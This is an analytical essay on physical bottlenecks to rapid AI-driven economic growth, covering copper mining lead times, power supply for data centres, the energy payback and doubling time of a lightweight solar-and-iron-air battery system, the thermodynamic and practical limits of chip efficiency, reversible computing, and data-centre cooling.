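The IEA projects that existing and announced copper mines will produce about 25% less copper than the world needs in 2035. The main cause is how long new mines take to open. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) examined 232 mining projects. The 203 operating mines took an average of 14 years from discovery to production. The other 29 have feasibility studies but haven't opened, and they are on track to average nearly 30 years. For copper mines alone, S&P Global gives an average of 17.5 years.

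It is misleading for Manalo to describe 30 years as five times the lead time of the 1990s, because the study covers only deposits found since 1990. No mine in it that opened in the 1990s could have taken more than ten years from discovery to opening. Manalo (2024) found a smaller increase, from 12.7 to 17.9 years over a decade and a half.

In the United States, permitting takes up roughly half to three-quarters of the time between exploration and the opening of a mine. A company typically spends two to three years getting a federal agency to accept its mine plan as complete, then five to seven on environmental review. The decision to build and construction itself take another three to eight years, according to S&P Global. Some of the permitting time goes to physical work, such as measuring water and wildlife over several seasons.

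The Resolution copper project in Arizona faces both legal and construction delays. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and a court blocked a necessary land transfer for a year, until March 2026. The project still needs state permits, and even with them construction would be slow because the ore lies at least a kilometre underground. Rio Tinto's copper chief now says production may not start until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after discovery.

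Superintelligence could start with copper deposits that have already been found. Of the 263 major deposits found since 1990, 165 aren't yet in production, and only 17 of those have reached construction or the stage just before production. AI could quickly complete most of the missing feasibility studies, apart from the drilling. If governments then approved the mines immediately, construction would take another three to eight years, or less if robot crews could speed it up. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity supply to take four years, so the mines built fastest would open before it was complete. Until the new mines opened, builders would depend on existing mines, scrap and copper that other buyers gave up.

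Governments might not approve new mines. Ecuador revoked the environmental licence of the Loma Larga gold project four months after granting it, because local people feared for their water. Mining companies can't move away from such resistance as easily as factory owners can, because they have to mine where the deposits are. Latin America alone has 55% of the copper in the major deposits found since 1990.

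## Building power plants fast enough

Data centres usually take less time to build than their power supply. Developers finish a data centre in one to two years. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places.

### How data centres get power today

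Most data centres run on grid power. Before connecting a large user, the grid operator must work out whether the grid can carry the load and what new equipment the connection would need. In Texas, large users (mostly data centres) had asked for 63 gigawatts by December 2024 and more than 230 by January 2026, although the state has never used more than 85 gigawatts at once. Developers won't build all of these projects, but the operator still has to study them. AGI could speed up the studies, but it would help less with the equipment, because transformer makers are short of special steel and skilled workers.

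Some developers avoid the queue by generating power on site, nearly always from gas. A data centre in Tennessee ran on more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025 until a 150-megawatt grid connection was ready. Such sites need spare turbines. Ten 100-megawatt turbines could supply one gigawatt, but if each works 95% of the time and they fail independently, all ten work together only 60% of the time. Keeping at least ten running 99.999% of the time, a typical target, takes 16. The IEA estimates that on-site plants need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines for each gigawatt of demand.

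Spare turbines make on-site power expensive. If turbines work only 85% of the time, on-site power costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large users in parts of Texas and Louisiana pay as little as $60 for grid power. Turbines also respond too slowly for AI training. In one case, the power drawn by a block of servers rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A typical turbine derived from an aircraft engine can change its output by only about half its capacity in a minute, so operators use batteries to cover the difference.

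Few data centres run on their own solar panels. Technology companies mostly sign contracts with solar and wind farms elsewhere, and other plants on the grid supply the power when those farms aren't producing. The IEA expects renewables to generate over a third of data centres' electricity in 2030 and gas about 30%. It expects the first small nuclear reactors for data centres around 2030.

### Whether power or chips will run short first

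Patel thinks power will be easier to expand than chip production because there are many ways to generate it. Only three companies make the turbines for large combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to run a steam turbine. But SemiAnalysis tracks 16 suppliers of gas-powered generating equipment, including ship engines, truck-style engines and fuel cells. Data centres have ordered hundreds of gigawatts from these suppliers.

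Data-centre developers can afford inefficient generating equipment. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks developers could pay $3,500. The extra $2 billion per gigawatt is 4% of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an hour on an H100 chip from $1.40 to about $1.50.

Patel also thinks the American grid has a lot of unused capacity, because operators build it for the hottest days of the year. Batteries and rarely used power plants could cover the peak hours, which might free 20% of a roughly one-terawatt grid, or 200 gigawatts, for data centres. Patel concedes that the regulation would be difficult, but worries more about labour. At its peak, a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take over 400,000 people,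 and the United States has only about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects factories in Asia to assemble whole sections of data centres so that fewer people have to work on site.

Grid regulators are more worried. Utility Dive reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, expects peak summer demand to grow by 224 gigawatts, or 24%, over ten years, mostly because of data centres. Robb (2026), NERC's president, told Congress in March that 13 of the 23 areas it assesses could run short of power over the same ten years.

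NERC's forecast of demand may be too low. If the United States keeps getting 72% of new AI compute, Patel's world forecasts for 2027 and 2028 imply about 90 gigawatts of new American demand in two years, 40% of what NERC expects in ten. The consultancy Grid Strategies argues that NERC is too pessimistic, and that correcting four of NERC's assumptions would show that every region could meet peak demand in 2030. One correction is that data centres may need much less power than expected, which looks unlikely given Patel's forecasts.

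Other warnings are less alarming than they sound. Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that data centres' power demand is growing 19% a year and the grid only 2%. But if data centres use 4% of a grid's power, 19% growth adds less than 1% to total demand. Their growth would take up the whole 2% only once they used about a tenth of the grid's power, a share Patel expects them to reach in the United States by 2028. Walton (2026) reports in *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* that the state's grid operator expects a shortfall of 225 megawatts in 2033 and 1,850 megawatts in 2036. Even the 2036 shortfall is less than the power used by two of today's largest data centres.

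NERC's outlook for this winter has improved, although demand is rising in 21 of the 23 areas. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) adds that grid operators can seek emergency federal authority to make data centres switch to their backup generators. Data centres may therefore lose grid power for some hours of the year well before they run out of places to connect.

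The IEA disagrees with Patel most about on-site power. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation at data centres by 2030, enough for 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand, while Patel expects on-site supply to provide about half of all new capacity by then. Satellite images support the IEA's caution, showing that by February 2026 builders hadn't started work on three-quarters of the 50 gigawatts of planned on-site plants that the agency tracked. Given the queue for turbines, the IEA also doubts that on-site power is faster than waiting for a grid connection.

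But its forecast of total demand already looks too low. In that forecast, AI data centres use about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 53 gigawatts. If they run at 70% of rated power on average, that requires about 76 gigawatts of capacity. On Patel's figures, the world would pass that level during 2027. The forecast is also based mainly on how many AI servers manufacturers expect to ship, so it isn't independent evidence that power will run short before chips.

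Patel's view is therefore most convincing for the next two years. It is weaker for 2030, when there could be enough EUV machines for 200 gigawatts of new AI compute a year. With cooling and other losses, that compute would need 240 to 260 gigawatts of additional power each year. The leading turbine makers can produce 50 to 60 gigawatts a year and are expanding cautiously. Solar manufacturers already supply more than 500 gigawatts of panels a year, but these average only about 80 gigawatts over day and night. Even if all of these turbines and panels went to AI, other equipment would have to supply nearly half of the power.

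### Energy payback limits growth

In the longer run, the energy needed to build power plants sets the speed limit. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. Its energy payback time, the time it takes to produce as much energy as went into making it, is ten days. If all the panels' output went into making more panels, their number would grow by at most 10% a day.

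More generally, let K be the number of panels, P the power each produces, E the energy needed to make one, and f the share of power that goes into making more. Then

dK/dt = f·P·K/E

The payback time is E/P, so the growth rate is f divided by the payback time. Since f can't exceed 1,

growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time

An economy that needs energy for everything it makes can't keep growing faster than its energy supply, so the same limit applies to the whole economy. With an energy payback time of one year, the economy couldn't double in less than 0.69 years, or about eight months. Doubling would take longer in practice because the economy would also need energy for things other than building power plants.

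Binder applied the same idea to every industry in the American input-output tables. An industry's payback time is how long it takes to make the amount of its own product needed, directly or indirectly, to build a second industry of the same size. Binder assumed robot labour, round-the-clock operation with maintenance, and no capital that exists only for human workers.

| Industry | Payback time today | If the economy ran on solar electricity |
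| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Compute | 10 days | 10 days |

With today's mix of energy sources, the economy's maximum growth rate is 1.15 per year, a doubling every seven months. If it replaced fossil fuels with electricity from ordinary solar farms, the rate would fall to 0.48, a doubling every 17 months, because solar panels take much more energy to build per unit of output than a gas plant. Engineering studies usually put the payback time of present-day energy systems closer to one year than to 19 months, so 0.48 may be somewhat too low.

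Better power plants would speed growth most in an economy that has given up fossil fuels, because with fossil fuels even free energy would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year. Without fossil fuels, the economy grows at 0.48 per year, so its copying time (one divided by the growth rate) is about 2.1 years. Free energy would reduce that to 0.7 years, so energy accounts for roughly 1.4 years. Cutting the payback time of solar power tenfold, to two months, would raise growth to roughly 1.2 per year. Most of the benefit would come well before solar power reached its physical limits.

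### A solar system designed to copy itself quickly

Binder designed the lightweight solar power system to have the shortest payback time that seems physically achievable after decades of engineering progress. Its payback time is short mainly because it uses less material. Better smelting would help much less, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy.

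An ordinary panel is heavy because it has to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder's panel only has to last one year, so it can be a plastic film that machines roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as a glass-covered panel.

The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures near-infrared. Each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Making a square metre of panel takes 4.1 megajoules of energy, about half of it to make the plastic sheets.

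At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The panel converts 25% of it under ideal conditions, and dust, heat and wiring take a fifth of the output:

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

Making the panel alone takes 4.1 million joules. At 40 watts, the panel generates that much energy in 102,000 seconds, or a little over a day. Generating a gigawatt would take 25 square kilometres of panels.

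Copper cables carry the current to a converter at the centre of each one-hectare field, which raises the voltage for transmission. The best converters today use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for such a fast expansion, so Binder uses ordinary silicon, which makes the converter heavier. The cables and converter add 1.9 megajoules per square metre, bringing the energy payback time to 1.7 days.

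That system produces nothing at night. Storage is hard to make without using a lot of energy, because the strength of chemical bonds both limits how much energy a material can hold and means that making the material takes energy. Binder avoids this problem with iron-air batteries, whose main ingredient is ordinary iron ore. Charging turns the ore into metallic iron, and during discharge the iron reacts with oxygen from the air.

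Building the battery takes 3.8 megajoules for each megajoule it can deliver. Supplying a steady watt through a 12-hour night takes 0.043 megajoules of storage, so the battery adds about 0.16 megajoules per watt. It returns only 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion, so the system also needs about a third more panels. With storage, the payback time is 4.3 days if the power is used where it is generated.

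Distance makes a large difference. The design sends power through aluminium cables on steel towers at 500,000 volts, and each kilometre adds more metal.

| Distance | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the spot | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

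Storage reduces the payback time of solar power once the transmission line is longer than some threshold between 500 and 1,000 kilometres. A line without storage has to carry the midday peak and stands idle at night, so it needs about two and a half times as much conductor as a line that carries the same energy steadily. Builders could avoid most of this extra conductor by putting factories and data centres next to the panels.

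If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to make, the 1,000-kilometre system with storage would generate the energy used to build it in 3.4 days instead of 10.4. No industry is likely to reach that minimum, so without changing the design, even superintelligence could shorten this time by at most a factor of about three by using less energy to make the materials.

### From a ten-day payback to a doubling time

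If payback time were the only limit, 10.4 days would allow a doubling every 7.2 days. But factories have to make the panels, cables and batteries, and building those factories also takes energy.

Binder measures the energy needed to build a factory by how long the factory must run before the same amount of energy has passed through it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes aluminium containing 62 terajoules a year, so it reaches that point after 16 days. That is negligible for a cell that runs for many years. But in an economy that doubles every two weeks, most factories are only a few weeks old, so the energy used to build them is spread over little output.

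The faster the economy grows, the younger its factories are, so their share of the cost rises with the growth rate g:

g × (T + g × S) = 1

T is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days. S is the sum, over all 36 production processes, of each one's share of T multiplied by its break-even time. Aluminium smelting accounts for 3 of the 10.4 days and breaks even after 16 days, so it contributes about 46 of the 154 in S. Solving the equation gives g = 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Binder then adds the time needed to make and install everything, which raises the doubling time to 16 days.

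| Design | Payback time | Doubling time with factories | With factories and lags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the spot, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On the spot, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Using power on the spot without storage cuts the payback time to a sixth of the last design's, but the doubling time falls by less than half, because the factories then account for most of the energy.

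The estimates of how quickly robots could build those factories are the weakest part of the calculation. The AI model Claude estimated two to three weeks for most factories and up to five for the hottest, such as aluminium smelters. Companies today take a year or more. For the 1,000-kilometre design with storage, the same equation would give a doubling time of about a month if every factory took six months to build, and about seven weeks if every factory took a year. Using factories as heavy as today's would also bring the doubling time to about a month, not counting lags. Delivery delays matter less. Binder finds that the doubling time stays within about a month even if delivery takes 12 days at every step between mine and solar field.

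Several parts of the design have never worked at scale. The best cells with two perovskite layers reach 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and complete panels would be less efficient, so Binder's figure of 25% is at the top of the plausible range. At 22%, the payback time would rise by less than half a day.

Durability is less certain, because moisture and sunlight break perovskites down and nobody has shown that such a thin film would survive a year outdoors. Durability would matter less while the system was growing quickly. If the system doubled every 16 days, only about 2% of its panels would be more than three months old. Once growth stopped, it would use 3% of its output to replace parts if they lasted a year, and 11% if they lasted three months.

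The battery depends on an iron, nitrogen and carbon catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. This problem looks manageable, because switching to simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

So energy supply probably wouldn't prevent doubling in weeks, but other industries might. Such fast growth also couldn't last long. A system that already supplied the world's 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days would cover all the land on Earth in four and a half months.

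### Why Binder chose solar over nuclear, fusion and fossil fuels

Binder expects that solar, fossil and nuclear power could all reach payback times of days to weeks at their physical limits, and excludes wind and hydropower as too limited in scale. The objection to nuclear fission is that reactors are large and complex and take years to build, which is too slow for an economy doubling every few weeks.

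The lag formula from earlier supports this for very fast growth. Suppose a reactor had a payback time of two weeks but took five years to build, with an average lag of 2.5 years. Then g = 26 × exp(−2.5g), which gives 1.2 per year, or a doubling every seven months. Shortening construction to one year would cut the doubling time to a little over two months, still far slower than solar.

But a doubling every seven months would be fast enough for the first years after AGI, when other industries could hardly double faster. Factories that mass-produced small reactors could shorten construction further. Construction time is therefore a weaker argument against nuclear power in that period, if engineers could make reactors with much less energy than today. If a reactor took five years to build and then one year to generate the energy used to build it, the number of reactors could double only every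 22 months.

Fuel is a better reason to doubt that fission could support a much larger economy. Today's reactors produce about 400 gigawatts and use about 65,000 tonnes of uranium a year. Producing 18 terawatts with the same kinds of reactors would use up the roughly 8 million tonnes in known deposits in under three years. Breeder reactors, which turn the more common form of uranium into fuel, could get dozens of times as much energy from each tonne, but few exist. Extracting uranium from seawater could also extend the supply.

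Fusion wouldn't have this problem, since one of its fuels, deuterium, is plentiful in seawater. Binder sets fusion aside because it remains speculative and would probably need even larger plants. No company yet sells electricity from fusion. Superintelligence might design a working plant quickly, but engineers would still have to build and test several versions before building thousands of copies.

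Fossil fuels have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Gas plants already work and quickly recoup the resources used to build them, but the fuel would run out after a few doublings of the economy, and burning it would release enormous amounts of carbon dioxide. The fastest route might therefore be to burn gas during the first doubling while building the factories for lightweight solar panels.

The United States uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. The first doubling of that supply, which takes four years in Binder's main estimate, would mean adding about 125 gigawatts of steady output a year. That is roughly what all the large gas turbines and solar panels the world now makes in a year could supply.

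## How much computing each unit of energy can yield

Compute is the product of power, operations per joule and the share of time chips are in use, so doubling operations per joule adds as much compute as doubling the power supply. A hundredfold gain in operations per joule would equal between six and seven doublings of the electricity supply, and Binder expects the first of those doublings to take about four years. Today's chips are still far from the physical limit on operations per joule.

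### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. The simplest example is a memory made of a box with a partition down the middle and one gas molecule inside. The molecule stands for 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half. To erase the memory, a machine has to bring the molecule to the left half, whichever half it started in. It can remove the partition and push a piston in from the right to the middle of the box.

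One molecule at temperature T exerts a pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up pressure times change in volume as V halves gives the work:

E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this minimum is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most 3.5×10²⁰ bits. Moving the piston quickly takes more energy. A colder chip could erase bits with less energy, but the refrigerator that pumps its heat back up to room temperature would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

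Ordinary logic routinely discards bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

### A 2026 chip against the limit

Nvidia's datasheet for the Vera Rubin generation gives each chip's peak speed for several number formats, and its performance charts assume 1,800 watts per chip. Dividing power by speed gives the energy per operation, in picojoules (10⁻¹² joules):

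| Number format | Operations per second | Energy per operation | Operations per joule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 4×10¹⁵ | 0.45 pJ | 2.2×10¹² |
| 8-bit | 17.5×10¹⁵ | 0.10 pJ | 9.7×10¹² |
| 4-bit | 35×10¹⁵ | 0.05 pJ | 1.9×10¹³ |

These are peak figures for the chip alone. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts Rubin's power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. It assumes only 10¹² operations per joule for real workloads, because chips spend much of their time and energy on things other than arithmetic.

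An 8-bit operation on today's chips takes 36 million times as much energy as erasing one bit at the Landauer limit, but each operation erases more than one bit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) reasons that an 8-bit operation must discard at least eight bits, because it takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, and rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3×10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³, which matches Rubin, and so estimates that efficiency could improve by roughly six orders of magnitude.

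Ten erasures per operation is very few. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a 4-bit multiplier with 28 gates and adders, and an 8-bit one needs about four times as many. If each discards about one bit, an 8-bit multiplication erases roughly 100 bits, which reduces the possible efficiency gain from 3.6 million-fold to 360,000-fold. Storing bits reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, according to the same paper, because heat would otherwise flip them at random. This reduces the possible gain further, to between 3,600-fold and 36,000-fold.

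Whole chips are much further from ten erasures per operation. Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If each of its 80 billion transistors erased a bit in every cycle, the Landauer minimum would be 0.4 watts, only about three orders of magnitude below the 700 watts the chip draws. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calculated a similar gap in the same way for an older server. This assumption overstates the number of erasures, since only about a tenth of transistors switch in a typical cycle. Still, it shows that much of Forethought's six orders of magnitude would have to come from doing each operation with far fewer erasures, as well as from using less energy for each erasure.

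### Why practical limits come earlier

Most of the energy in a chip goes into moving data. To send a bit along a wire, the chip has to charge the wire, which takes about CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2×10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, and Ho and colleagues found that this didn't change between 2007 and 2022. They estimate that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. Charging that much wire to 0.7 volts takes 2.4×10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 8,000 times the Landauer limit, not counting the energy used by the transistor itself.

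Moving data over longer distances takes far more energy. Sending a bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, more than a 16-bit operation on Rubin. For the H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 11.7 picojoules for each bit fetched from the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as 360 operations. Ho and colleagues give a lower figure for memory, about 5 picojoules per bit, which would reduce that to about 150 operations.

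When a language model writes an answer for one user, it uses each number it fetches from memory for only one multiplication and one addition, so over 98% of this energy goes to memory on either estimate. Operators avoid most of this waste by using each fetched number to answer many users at once. Memory's energy efficiency has also improved more slowly than that of logic. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy of a 32-bit operation fell almost threefold between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre processes, while reading 64 bits from ordinary memory stayed at about 1,300 picojoules.

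Leakage is a smaller problem for now. Transistors let a little current through even when they are off, and with older designs an 80-billion-transistor chip would have lost about 520 watts this way. A newer transistor shape cut that to about a hundredth of a watt. Leakage still limits how far designers can lower the voltage, which would otherwise be the best way to save energy. Going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut the energy per switch twelvefold, but transistors switch slowly at such low voltages and so leak for longer during each operation. One analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, which would only halve the energy per switch.

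Ho and colleagues combined plausible best values for transistors and wires to estimate that conventional chips could reach at most 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, giving a range of 40 to 1,000 times. Forethought's estimate that efficiency could improve by two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm comes from this one, so the two aren't independent. By the same method, Rubin's efficiency could still improve about 130-fold at 16 bits and 240-fold at 4 bits.

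The estimate could be too high for real workloads, because it is based on short wires inside the arithmetic units and leaves out the energy used to move data to and from memory. It could also be too low, because it excludes optical links, analogue circuits and chips that compute inside their memory. The human brain is some evidence that a large gain is possible. It runs on 20 watts, and Sharma cites estimates that it performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would make it 5 to 500 times as efficient as Rubin at 8 bits. However, there is no agreed definition of an operation in a brain.

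The Splitting Infinity blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues against expecting much from alternatives to conventional chips. Optical parts are 10 to 100 times larger than transistors, small errors build up in analogue circuits, and superconducting circuits need extreme cold. The post adds that many companies have tried to replace conventional chips and none has succeeded. That record is better evidence about the next few years than about what superintelligence could achieve, because each alternative had to compete with conventional chips while their efficiency was doubling about every two years. Competing would be much easier once conventional chips stopped improving.

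### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never discards information could in principle use less energy than the limit. The outputs of a reversible gate contain enough information to recover its inputs. For example, a gate could take in bits *a* and *b* and output *a* along with a bit that is 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. A reversible circuit computes its answer, copies it, and then runs the steps backwards, which returns the memory that held intermediate results to its starting values without erasing anything.

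The circuit also has to recover the electrical energy in its wires. In an ordinary chip, the full voltage drives current through a transistor, which turns ½CV² into heat at each switch however slowly the input changes. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually instead, over a time T, and later draws the charge back into the power supply. If R is the resistance of the path, the loss is

E = (RC/T) × CV²

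for T much longer than RC. With T at 100 times RC, the circuit loses a fiftieth as much as an ordinary one.

Thornton (2026) explains in *RENESIS* that reversible logic matters long before chips reach the Landauer limit, because an adiabatic gate that erases a bit has no path for returning the charge. It therefore loses the full switching energy, about a million times kT ln 2.

These energy savings require slower operation and more hardware. Halving the energy loss makes each operation take about twice as long, and leakage eventually cancels the benefit because slower circuits leak for longer. Most designs also carry each signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. Running the computation backwards adds steps, and the power supply that ramps the voltage up and down also loses energy.

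If a reversible chip ran 100 times more slowly than an ordinary one and used a fiftieth of the energy per operation, matching the ordinary chip's output would take about 200 times as many transistors. Replacing a gigawatt's worth of Rubin processors with such chips would cut the power draw to about 20 megawatts, but would take 11 million leading-edge wafers instead of 55,000. That is more than all the EUV machines in use in March 2026 could print in a year. Reversible circuits give off little heat, so designers could stack many layers of them in one chip, but a fab would still have to make every layer. Reversible computing therefore makes sense only when energy or cooling is scarcer than chips, and chips seem more likely to be scarcer in the first years after superintelligence.

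The technology is also very young. The London startup Vaire Computing has built a reversible test chip called Ice River, with the energy-recycling power supply on the chip, as Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes. It cut power use by around 30%, according to TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. Conventional chips gain about that much efficiency in a year. Vaire's first test chip contained only simple circuits such as adders, made on a 22-nanometre process, and the company told eeNews Europe that it hadn't optimised them.

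### How long the remaining room would last

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the most widely used trend, a doubling every two years. For Nvidia's best chip of each year, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found a faster rate of 55% at 16 bits. In leading AI supercomputers, performance per watt grew 34% a year from 2019 to 2025, somewhat more than the 25% implied by dividing the growth in their performance by the growth in their power use. The time needed for a given gain is

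time = ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth factor)

| Growth in operations per joule | 100-fold gain | Million-fold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.34-fold a year (AI supercomputers, 2019–2025) | 16 years | 47 years |
| 1.4-fold a year (Epoch AI's trend) | 14 years | 41 years |
| 1.55-fold a year (Nvidia's best chips) | 10 years | 31 years |
| Ten times as fast as Epoch AI's trend | 16 months | 4 years |

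The recent trend is weaker than these rates suggest, because much of the progress has come from using shorter numbers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's AI chips improved about 30-fold per watt in eight years. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers contributed a factor of two. Without it, the gain is about 15-fold, or 40% a year. Designers can't repeat this many times, because halving a 4-bit number twice leaves a single bit.

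The energy efficiency of 16-bit arithmetic has recently stopped improving. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the energy per operation at 1.28 picojoules for Nvidia's A100 in 2020 and 0.44 for the B200 in 2024. Nvidia's newer Rubin needs 0.45. Nvidia has instead concentrated on 4-bit arithmetic, which Rubin performs four times as fast as the B200 for 1.8 times the power. The efficiency of data movement is also improving slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per watt grew only 19% a year, a rate at which a hundredfold gain would take 26 years.

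Superintelligence could find better designs much faster than people do, but design alone cannot deliver all the remaining gains. In the middle of their ranges, Ho and colleagues assume wires a fifth as long as today's, with a third of the capacitance per unit length, at about 0.25 volts. Those three changes alone would cut the energy of charging each wire more than 100-fold, and all of them need new manufacturing processes. The chip industry's 2022 roadmap projected much smaller changes by 2037, with the spacing of transistors shrinking from 48 to 38 nanometres and the voltage falling to about 0.6 volts. This would reduce the energy per wire by a factor of 1.7.

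If efficiency improved ten times as fast as it does today, it would rise 29-fold every year. Google takes two to three years to design, make and deploy a new chip. At the current gain per generation, that would have to shrink to about three months, but making a single batch of wafers already takes that long. If a generation took a year, each would have to be 29 times as efficient as the one before. One or two gains of that size might be possible if superintelligence found a much better way to arrange memory and logic on existing processes. A series of them would need new processes, which have taken chipmakers years to bring to full yield.

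More efficient chips also raise total compute only as fabs make them. If chips ten times as efficient as the old ones used half the stock's power, the whole stock would do 5.5 times as much computing as before on the same total power. Operators short of electricity could gain more by replacing their old chips, but the replacements would use wafers that could otherwise go to new data centres.

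## Getting rid of heat on Earth

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, however efficient the chip is. A one-gigawatt data centre therefore produces about one gigawatt of heat. Operators have to move that heat from the transistors to the outdoor air, and the planet eventually has to radiate it into space.

### Cooling chips and racks

Heat flux is heat flow per unit of area. The H100's 700 watts, spread over 8.6 square centimetres (the area of the largest chip that fabs can print), give a flux of about 80 watts per square centimetre, 800 times that of full sunlight.

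Air can't carry away enough heat when operators pack many chips closely together. Warming a cubic metre of air by 1°C takes about 1.2 kilojoules, compared with about 4,200 for water. If the coolant warms by 10°C, a 130-kilowatt rack needs nearly 11 cubic metres of air per second, or 3 litres of water per second. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the practical limit for air cooling alone at 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack.

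Racks passed that level some time ago. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) puts the next generation of racks at up to 130 kilowatts, about 19 times the 2021 level, and cites projections of 500 to 600 kilowatts. Nvidia's Rubin racks hold 72 chips at 1,800 watts each, so the chips alone already draw about 130 kilowatts.

Engineers can cool chips that give off much more heat than these. Rubin's cold plates have very narrow channels, which bring more water into contact with hot metal. In a laboratory, a similar design used 0.9 watts per square centimetre for pumping and removed 3,000 watts per square centimetre. This is nearly 40 times the H100's heat flux, so in principle designers could stack dozens of layers of H100-like circuits if coolant could reach the inner layers.

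Heat would still prevent builders from packing transistors as tightly as physics otherwise allows. A reader's comment on David Rosenthal's blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) cites a 2003 calculation that switches at maximum density would give off 5 to 10 million watts per square centimetre, compared with about 6,000 from the surface of the sun. This limits how small a computer can be, but builders can spread the same transistors over a larger area.

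### Water and dry cooling

Data centres release heat outdoors in two main ways. A dry cooler blows air over pipes of hot coolant, like a car radiator, and works only while the coolant is hotter than the air. A cooling tower evaporates water, which can bring the coolant below the air temperature. When neither is enough, operators turn on chillers, large refrigerators that use much more electricity.

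Hotter coolant makes chillers almost unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues simulated liquid cooling in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. When water entered the racks at 33°C, cooling towers could provide enough cooling without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone. Dry coolers needed water at 49°C to do the same. Nvidia's Rubin can run on 45°C water, which would let dry coolers work almost all year on 77% of the world's land.

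A data centre without chillers would draw 7 to 8% more power than its computing equipment, provided its electrical systems were very efficient. Future designs could cut this to 3 or 4%. At 7 to 8%, 200 gigawatts of AI compute might need about 215 gigawatts of supply, instead of the 240 to 260 implied by Patel's allowance of 20 to 30%. Operators can make that saving only once, and hot coolant increases leakage current in the chips. For data centres with cooling towers, Zhang and colleagues found that total energy use was lowest with water at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco.

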